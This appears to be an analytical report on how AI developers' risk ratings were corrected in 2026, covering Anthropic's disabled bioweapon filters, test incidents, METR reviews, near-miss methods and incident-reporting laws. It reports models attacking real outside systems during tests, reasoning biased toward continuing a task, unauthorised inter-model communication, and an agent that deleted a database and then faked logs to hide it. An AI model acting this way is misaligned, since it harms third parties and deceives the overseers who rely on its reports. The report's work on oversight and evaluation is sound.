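Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first in the series, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk and mostly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk that its models would sabotage an organisation that relies on them as "very low but not negligible". It gave the same rating to the risk that they would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low" and the risk from novel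 weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

None of these ratings came with a number, and Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "low" from "medium". A later change of rating therefore shows the direction of the correction, but not whether the first rating understated the risk by a factor of two or of ten.

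### A missing safeguard that hid its own evidence

Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its second risk report, on August 14, 2026. According to figures from that report in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access without the filters and produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each.

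The cause was a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have passed suspicious conversations on for review. Reviewers can normally use the logs to find what a filter has let through. With both disabled, the contractors' traffic produced no alerts, and it would have produced none whether or not anyone had misused the models. Anthropic needed to go back to the raw transcripts to find out.

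The February report listed the filters among Anthropic's protections and said that Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from them. The contractors were also exempt, but outside vendors had vetted them. Anthropic now says that the checks at many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less well-resourced attackers it worries about.

For the later review, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message people had sent on the platforms in those eleven months for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that might have served either harmless or harmful ends, but no clearly concerning misuse.

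A malicious contractor could have hidden among the red-teamers, however, because their requests would have looked much alike. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If all 30 were clean, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be malicious, at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that a reader can tell a malicious request from a tester's imitation of one, and that the model used for the first screening missed nothing.

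Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But six months after publishing its rating for February, it raised that rating from "very low" to "low" for two reasons. The February analysis had not considered the feedback platforms, and the discovery made it more likely that similar, unknown problems existed. The second reason would hold even if all 133 million exchanges had been harmless. The February analysis missed a large gap that existed for nine months, so its failure to find other gaps is weaker evidence that there were none.

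The February rating was therefore lenient in that Anthropic's own systems already contained evidence for a higher one. Nothing suggests that the company knew about that evidence.

In April 2026, Anthropic also learned, only through an outside tip, that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to models on the same platforms. The access lasted several weeks. For about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

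### Tests that reached real outside systems

In August, Anthropic replaced its sabotage category with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which covers harm from models that act against their developer's intentions, and rated this risk "low". By then it had discovered that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, had left it available.

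The dates below come from the assessment Anthropic published in September and from a letter to the company by Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | First incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6 |
| February | Anthropic rates the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible" |
| April | Earliest of three further incidents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses a similar failure in its own tests |
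| July 23 | Anthropic starts to search its test records |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses the three incidents from April onwards |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes the "low" rating |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident and withdraws its first explanation of the others |

The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and the April one for about three. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), acknowledging that its security drive that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact.

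Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. A random sample of one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one in a hundred would have had a 6% chance. In either case, the reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened.

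The first search also missed a group of transcripts in which internet access had been open. Anthropic found these while collecting material for METR, and the January incident was among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four again is some evidence that the search worked, but a method that finds four out of four known cases could still miss up to 53% of such cases, at 95% confidence. Anthropic also knew by then what the four looked like, which probably made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

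It is less clear that the "low" rating corrected the one from February. The earlier rating was mainly about Opus 4.6 and the later one about Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, so the rating could have risen only because the models had become more dangerous. Anthropic linked the change to the incidents. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. The February sabotage rating, unlike the biological-weapons rating, was not revised. But the January incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened before the February report came out.

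Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, the last of which rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz objects that the total can't be "very low" if one part is "low". The objection is right about the total, although Anthropic confines most of its analysis to unintended misalignment. Mowshowitz found the problem by reading the argument, so no failure was needed to reveal it.

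Anthropic also corrected its account of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures and, based on the models' written reasoning, wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran the incidents from various points while changing the evidence in front of the model. In the most serious case, involving Mythos 5, making it clearer that the outside systems were real did little to change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, six weeks after the July explanation, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

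Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe because nobody had built a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. In a simulated copy of one of the situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so a handful of runs would have exposed the behaviour. Two newer models still took such actions about 30% of the time. They did so only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

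METR, an outside evaluator, came close to predicting the problem. In March 2026, it reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). It broadly agreed with the company but warned that other misbehaviour might remain undetected, partly because models can recognise tests and behave better in them. The January incident was already in Anthropic's records by then. METR was right that some misbehaviour had gone undetected, but its explanation does not fit well, since the models misbehaved during tests.

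After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment in real time. Partners must now check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and state in the instructions what the model may and may not touch. Anthropic also signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic found a weakness in another new safeguard, a monitor that reads models' written reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated.

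### How much AI was speeding up research

The third dispute is about how much AI has accelerated the development of better AI. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

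METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because, since Opus 4.6 came out, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not automate research in any key field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate. It applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, which it described in April as significantly more capable than any of its earlier models.

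In the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as an early warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives two conditions for this warning. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI.

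METR had access to a private version of the August report, which was worded less definitely. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

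METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks it's plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a longer study of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence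 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

The sentence in the August report is consistent with these figures, since 1.9 is less than 2, but METR objects to its emphasis. A reader told only that the factor had not reached 2 could have imagined 1.3, while the company's private estimate was very close to the threshold. Whether the threshold had been reached also depends on whether one counts all of the extra speed or only the part due to AI. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, so if the total factor is 1.9, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study, reads Anthropic's policy differently and believes the company had already crossed the threshold.

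Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, but it could apply to almost any fact about how quickly a company's research is going.

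Anthropic changed its position within days. In early November, it stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, less than three months after the August report, it declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

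The cautious wording in August may have an explanation other than self-interest, because people outside the company had also expected less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Independent evaluators can be wrong in the same direction as the developer, and comparing their assessments would then not reveal the error.

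METR has also qualified one of its own earlier results. In an experiment in early 2025, it found that software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A year later, METR (2026) thought that AI was probably helping developers more than it had during that experiment. The new data were only weak evidence of how much more, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. The first result may well have been right for the tools of early 2025. An AI assessment can go out of date within a year without having been wrong, so a record of corrections also has to distinguish outdated assessments from lenient ones.

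### Corrections elsewhere

In OpenAI's case, unlike Anthropic's, somebody did see the warning signs. According to a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, which Casar's letter cites, one of its teams had noticed as early as late May that models were communicating in unauthorised ways, but nobody escalated the matter. OpenAI disclosed the failure about two months later, on July 21. It then isolated the research model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. A company's claim that it monitors its models can therefore be true even when nobody acts on what the monitoring finds.

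A model from Meta also broke into a real company's systems during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

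These events show that containment failed at several organisations, but they are not full corrections, in which a developer revises a published risk estimate. The Next Web found, when it covered the August report, that no rival had published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards.

### Assessments that held up

Later evidence has sometimes supported an assessment. METR accepted the February conclusion about automated research. It also accepted the August conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low, this time with far better access. Anthropic privately estimated its acceleration at just below two, and METR later calculated 1.9. The search through 481 million transcripts fits Anthropic's view that severe incidents of this type were exceptional.

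The supporting evidence varies in strength. METR's tests of Opus 4.6 were direct evidence of what the model could do. The lack of public reports that it had automated a field of research was much weaker evidence, since a company that had managed this might not have disclosed it. METR's agreement about the overall risk in November was another expert judgement, not an outcome.

Assessments that events have shown to be too cautious are harder to find. In finance, some cities with harsh bond ratings kept borrowing and repaid their debts, which showed that the ratings were too low. An AI developer that overestimates a model's danger may keep it out of public use, and so never learn that it would have been harmless. Anthropic, for example, has no plans to release Model 2. Whatever its reasons, public use will not show whether it rated that model's risk too high or too low. Similarly, when a filter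 blocks a harmless request, the developer does not see that answering it would have done no harm. Corrections will therefore tend to raise estimates of risk, even if developers err in both directions.

### What the corrections tested

The missing filter contradicted claims about safeguards, and the vendors' weak screening contradicted a claim about procedure. The test incidents concerned the models' behaviour, and the dispute over research concerned their capabilities. No catastrophe occurred, so none of these cases tested the stated probability of one. Anthropic changed two ratings of that probability, but it inferred the changes from the lower-level failures.

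The overall ratings were also hard to overturn. In May, METR rejected the argument for one rating but still accepted the rating itself. In August, Anthropic raised another rating but maintained that its arguments supported the old one. A rating of "low" has no agreed numerical meaning, so it is compatible with nearly every discovery short of a disaster, and readers cannot say in advance what evidence would count against it.

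Changes to definitions also make it harder to compare one report with the next. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. By August it covered only AI that could replace scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold, so they might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz accepts that developers sometimes need to loosen a rule but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross the existing threshold. When S&P revises its methods and data, it recalculates the old figures. To score AI assessments fairly, someone would have to apply the old and new definitions side by side.

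Most of these corrections took between six weeks and seven months, less than the three years over which Moody's downgraded the worst mortgage securities. But we can measure these delays only for errors that somebody has found. If half of all errors were found after six months and the other half after ten years, the average delay in a list compiled at the end of the first year would be six months. S&P's static pools avoid this bias, but nobody has made a similar fixed list of the claims in AI risk reports that includes those not yet found to be wrong.

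Reviewers' access also affects which errors they find. After eleven weeks inside the company, METR found that the August report understated the acceleration. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review of that kind is much less likely than one conducted inside the company to discover that somebody has switched off a filter.

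For the August report, Anthropic also tried a reviewer with wide access but little independence, Mythos 5, which was one of the models under assessment. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, Mythos 5 judged the section largely faithful but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it considered among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fully addressing them. A month later, Anthropic described Mythos 5's biased reasoning in the most serious of the test incidents.

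Counting corrections is a bad way to compare developers, because the count depends on how hard each one looks and how much it publishes. Suppose two developers each have ten serious faults in their safeguards. One finds six and discloses them all, while the other finds two and discloses one. The first appears six times as careless, although it has four undiscovered faults left and the second has eight. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them. His opinion assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst. Customers and legislators may be less generous, and a developer that expects them to punish each admission has a reason to search less.

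## Can incidents and near misses stand in for catastrophes?

Incidents and near misses could stand in for AI catastrophes, but only if changes in how often they happen predict changes in the risk of catastrophe. Medical researchers use similar substitutes, called surrogate endpoints. Doctors testing a drug to prevent heart attacks may have to follow thousands of patients for years before they see enough heart attacks to tell whether it works. To get an answer sooner, they often use an earlier event or measurement that is supposed to predict heart attacks.

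Counting near misses could make it much easier to tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one. In the earlier example, each evaluator has ten systems, with a yearly catastrophe risk per system of 0.1% for the strict evaluator and 1% for the lenient one. If there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, the strict evaluator's systems will average one near miss a year and the lenient one's will average ten. The chance of five or more in a year is then 0.4% for the strict evaluator and 97% for the lenient one. A single year of near misses would therefore distinguish the two better than 33 years without a catastrophe. But this works only if the ratio of 100 to 1 is the same for both evaluators and does not change from year to year.

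### A surrogate that worked and one that misled

Lowering a patient's blood pressure brings no immediate benefit, but it prevents heart attacks and strokes. For this reason, Ellenberg (1993) notes in *Surrogate endpoints*, trials of new blood pressure drugs need only show that the drugs lower it. Later evidence supports using blood pressure as a surrogate. Across 123 trials with 613,815 participants, each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) cut the risk of major cardiovascular disease by about a fifth.

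Irregular heartbeats also looked like a promising surrogate for death. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,498 patients either a placebo or one of two such drugs, encainide and flecainide. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so judged by the surrogate, the treatment worked. But suppressing the beats with these drugs did not prevent deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

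In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the key one is that the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect on the true outcome:

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the risk of the true outcome at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then, and Z is the treatment. For example, once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure over time, learning which drug the patient took should not change the estimated risk of a stroke. The arrhythmia drugs failed this condition because the risk for a patient with a regular heartbeat depended on whether a drug had produced it. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria important in concept but of limited use in practice.

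For AI, Z would be a safety measure and S the record of near misses. To check the condition, researchers need data on both the surrogate and the true outcome. Cardiologists have such data because heart attacks are common, but nobody has it for AI catastrophes. Researchers could still test the idea on smaller harms, for example by checking whether a drop in blocked fraud attempts predicts a drop in successful fraud.

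Ellenberg also warns that a surrogate valid for one kind of treatment may fail for another that works differently. A count of near misses might correctly show the benefit of tighter access controls but mislead about the benefit of further training. A treatment can also help without affecting the surrogate. Interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disease from serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that doctors had expected it to change. Similarly, a reliable emergency shutdown could make an AI catastrophe much less likely without preventing any near misses.

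### How the nuclear regulator weighs a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how close each near miss came to disaster, using a method described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Staff review every event report that plant operators have to file and pick out those that might matter. For each of these, they estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. If equipment was out of order but no emergency occurred, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted.

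An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000 it is an "important" precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 it is "significant" and goes into reports to Congress.

On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds of up to about 130 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two diesel generators supplied its safety systems for about 25 hours. During that time, debris clogged a strainer in the water system that cooled one generator, but operators opened a bypass and the generator kept running.

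*Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) estimated that the chance of core damage had been 8 in 10,000. The analysis assigns a 100% chance of failure to whatever failed that day, such as the power lines and the strainer, and leaves equipment that worked, such as the generators, with its ordinary chance of failing. The analyst then identifies each combination of further failures that would end in core damage, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds the results.

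| What else would have had to go wrong | Chance, in 10,000 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators fail, as do both high-pressure systems for pumping water into the reactor; power is not back in 30 minutes | 2.3 | 35% |
| Both generators fail; operators cannot vent the containment building; power is not back in 12 hours | 0.9 | 15% |
| Both generators fail, and so do the portable ones | 0.6 | 10% |
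| Both generators fail, and operators do not declare the long power cut that would bring in the portable equipment | 0.5 | 8% |
| All other paths | 2.1 | 33% |

These best estimates add up to about 6.4 in 10,000. The mean is higher, at 8 in 10,000, because the true value could be further above the best estimate than below it. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 1 to 20 in 10,000.

Much of the result depends on the portable generators and pumps that the plant kept for such emergencies. Without them, the chance would have been 78 in 10,000. Hunter had no established figures for their reliability. The NRC's standard model used figures for permanently installed equipment, but early data suggested that portable generators fail to start 3 to 10 times as often. Hunter assumed that portable equipment fails three times as often. Assuming ten times as often would have raised the result to 12 in 10,000.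 For the chances that staff would make mistakes with the equipment, the model's developers used placeholders they thought reasonable. If those chances were five times as high, the result would be 19 in 10,000.

NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* shows that the first estimate was 10 in 10,000, exactly the threshold for a significant precursor. After comments from the plant's operator and an industry group, the NRC revised the analysis and the result fell just below the threshold. The revision concerned the technical question of how soon the plant could have regained outside power, but reasonable modelling choices could have put the event on either side of the threshold. Critics prefer the estimate that leaves out the portable equipment, nearly 100 in 10,000. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *Fukushima 10 years later* also reports that the NRC at first declined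 to look more closely at the risk and did so only after a member of its staff dissented.

The NRC tracks these events over time. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that staff reviewed 165 event reports from 2024, analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors. They learned of a tenth from an inspection because the operator had not filed an event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, with no significant trend in their overall rate.

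Even these estimates cannot be scored against accidents. Duane Arnold and one other important precursor made up about 65% of the decade's total risk from precursors, so the total was probably at least 14 in 10,000. If the true total were ten times that, the chance of a decade without core damage would still have been about 98.6%. The best reason to trust the estimates is that engineers can check many of the probabilities used to calculate them. For instance, plants start their diesel generators regularly, so engineers can use a long record to estimate the chance that one fails to start.

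### The same calculation for an AI incident

Suppose a user gets past a model's filters and obtains working code for attacking the equipment that controls an electricity grid. An hour later, one of the developer's reviewers notices the conversation and closes the account. Under the NRC's method, an analyst sets the filters' probability of failure to 1 and leaves the reviewer's at its usual value, even though the reviewer succeeded. The probabilities in this table are invented.

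| Remaining barrier | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| A reviewer notices the conversation in time | 10% |
| The user lacks the will or skill to attack | 5% |
| The grid operator's defences stop the attack | 20% |
| Engineers restore power before more than 50 people die | 10% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. On the NRC's scale, this would be an important precursor.

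The developer could measure the first figure, but the second is little more than a guess, and multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If all four figures are too low by a factor of three, the true chance is 81 in 10,000. If all four are too high by the same factor, it is about 1 in 800,000. Independent errors would partly cancel out, so the estimate would likely be within a factor of about nine of the true chance. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone who is optimistic about one barrier is likely to be optimistic about the others.

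Shared causes can produce larger errors than bad guesses. Suppose all four averages in the table are correct, but the 5% of users who would attack are experts. They evade review 50% of the time, defeat the grid's defences 60% of the time, and do enough damage to delay repairs 40% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 60 in 10,000. Multiplying the averages understates this by a factor of 60, because they are failure rates for all users, most of whom would not attack a power grid.

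The storm at Duane Arnold shows the same weakness in hardware. It cut outside power and filled the water with debris. NRC's *Information Notice 2021-03* (2021) points out that the generators needed the water system for cooling and the water system needed the generators for power. Hunter allowed for the debris by assuming that 12.6% of such blockages would affect both strainers. There is no comparable figure for AI barriers. If a developer uses a second copy of the same model to review conversations, one trick might work on both copies.

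A rough estimate could still cast doubt on an evaluator's claim. Suppose an evaluator gives a system a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and 50 incidents like the one above happen in a year. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 0.5%. Either the evaluator was too lenient or the barriers are stronger than the table assumes. To defend the 0.1% figure, the evaluator would have to identify the stronger barrier, which others could then test.

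### What the public databases contain

The publicly searchable AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 entries. It and a similar collection, AIAAIC, rely mainly on news stories and public submissions. These databases are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they leave out anything that no journalist, court or user noticed.

Researchers have built smaller, more detailed sets of incidents. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judges which control outside the model could have prevented or limited each one. In one case, a coding agent deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. The cause of an incident can be hard to establish. In another case, reports linked a 13-hour disruption at Amazon to its coding agent Kiro,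 but Amazon blamed badly configured access controls.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 public incidents by the part of the system that failed. In 19 of them (53%), no alarm went off, and people learned of the problem from an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Only five were evaluation failures, in which the tests or monitoring that should have caught a problem were at fault. No alarm went off in any of these five, because Bajaj defines the category that way. The median time to detection was 720 hours for the five evaluation failures and 72 hours for all 36 incidents. Bajaj chose the incidents by hand, so these figures describe only the sample.

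Bajaj believes that five is a substantial undercount, because nothing alerts people to a faulty test and users can seldom trace their complaints to it. Lawsuits concern the harm rather than the test that failed to predict it. The counting method also lowers the number, because Bajaj gives each incident a single class. If an evaluator misses a flaw that later causes harm, the incident may count only as a failure of the model. Anyone who wants to score evaluators would have to ask, for every incident, whether an earlier assessment should have predicted it.

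### What developers have to report

Legal duties to report incidents could fill some of the gaps in the public databases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice for developers sets specific deadlines.

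| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
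| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| What the public gets | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | A yearly report from the office | No regular publication of reports |

California's rules would not cover most near misses. Stealing a model or losing control of one counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, the reviewer in the power-grid example would have nothing to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm that has already happened, although the code's category for security breaches includes model theft.

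New York, California and the proposed FRONTIER Act all define catastrophic risk with a threshold of about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab objects that the New York office lacks the necessary expertise. The RAISE Act also does not require independent assessment. Developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors, so some incidents may have no outside assessment to compare with.

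The NRC publishes its full analyses of individual precursors and runs a searchable public database of every precursor since the programme began. But California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so an outsider could learn from the yearly summary that there had been, say, six incidents, but not which models were involved or who had assessed them.

### Why a falling count may not mean falling risk

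Like a count of corrections, a count of incidents depends on how hard the developer looks. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and finds 20 of them, then improves its monitoring and finds 30 of the next year's 60. Reported incidents have risen by 50%, although actual incidents have fallen by 40%. Two independent searches of the same logs can help estimate the true number. If the first search finds 30 incidents, the second finds 20, and ten appear in both, the second has found a third of the incidents found by the first. Its 20 incidents are therefore probably about a third of all incidents, which makes the total about 60. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same subtle cases. The NRC also uses inspectors as a check, and they found the 2024 precursor for which the operator had filed no report.

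Incident counts also have to be divided by a measure of use. The United States had about 95 power reactors in the decade to 2024, so 74 precursors is about one for every 13 years of reactor operation. AI developers rarely publish usage figures that precise. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third, but the public sees only the doubling. The right unit of use is also unclear, because an agent that works alone for a day has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question.

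Mistakes with denominators are easy to make. Bajaj proposes a limit on failures per 1,000 requests, with serious failures counting more, and gives the example of a credit system with a limit of 1. The system's failures have a total weight of 5 in 100,000 requests, or 0.05 per 1,000. That is 5% of the limit, but Bajaj puts it at 50%.

Developers can also train away the kind of event that gets reported without removing its cause. After an incident like the deleted database, a developer might train its model not to delete files. The risk falls if the model becomes more careful and more honest about its mistakes, but the incident count falls just as much if the model merely learns to cover them up in ways the monitors miss. In that case the count is no longer a valid surrogate, for the same reason that regular heartbeats were not. One safeguard is to keep some kinds of incident out of training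 and check whether they also become less common. If file deletions fall by 90% but falsified logs, which the training left alone, do not fall at all, the training has probably left the underlying cause in place.

Finally, common failures may have different causes from catastrophic ones. Many of the cases Ng and colleagues list involve false statements, such as invented court decisions or a refund policy that an airline did not have. Checking a model's statements against a reliable source would prevent many of these, but it would do little to stop a skilled attacker. Suppose carelessness causes 95% of all incidents and attackers cause the rest, including every one that could become a catastrophe. Halving the incidents caused by carelessness would cut the total by 47.5% and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

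Weighting incidents by severity, as the NRC does, helps with this last problem, since two of the 74 precursors accounted for most of the risk. But the weights come from the same uncertain barrier estimates, and rare events dominate the weighted total, so that total can change sharply from year to year by chance.

### Matching an incident to an evaluator's claim

Incidents are more useful for testing claims about single barriers than the overall probability of catastrophe. Suppose an evaluator predicted before a model's release that reviewers would catch 90% of conversations like the one about the power grid within a day. A year later, investigators identify 12 such conversations and find that reviewers missed four. If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of four or more misses would be about 2.6%. The true miss rate is probably higher than four in 12, because investigators are least likely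 to know about the conversations that reviewers missed.

Incidents can be used to score an assessment only if the evaluator stated the claim in advance, with a number and a description of the cases it covers. The incident record also has to identify the exact model version, the active safeguards, the barriers that failed and how the problem was discovered. Otherwise an evaluator could be blamed for a failure that occurred because the developer removed a filter after the assessment, or could avoid blame by claiming that this had happened. The incidents that led Anthropic to change its published ratings could be compared with its earlier claims largely because the company disclosed the models and dates involved.

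The logs must also be hard to alter afterwards, and Ng and colleagues describe one way to make them so. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used to calculate the next entry's hash. This exposes tampering as long as someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash, but it cannot reveal an event that the system never logged.

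Someone then has to hold both the assessments and the incident reports. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do this, because developers that follow the code of practice send it incident reports as well as a report on each model's risks and safeguards. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports too, along with summaries of how large developers assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Either office could list assessments by evaluator, including assessments with no known incidents, and publish how often later events had contradicted each evaluator's claims. It would have to name the evaluators, but it wouldn't have to reveal how any attack worked.

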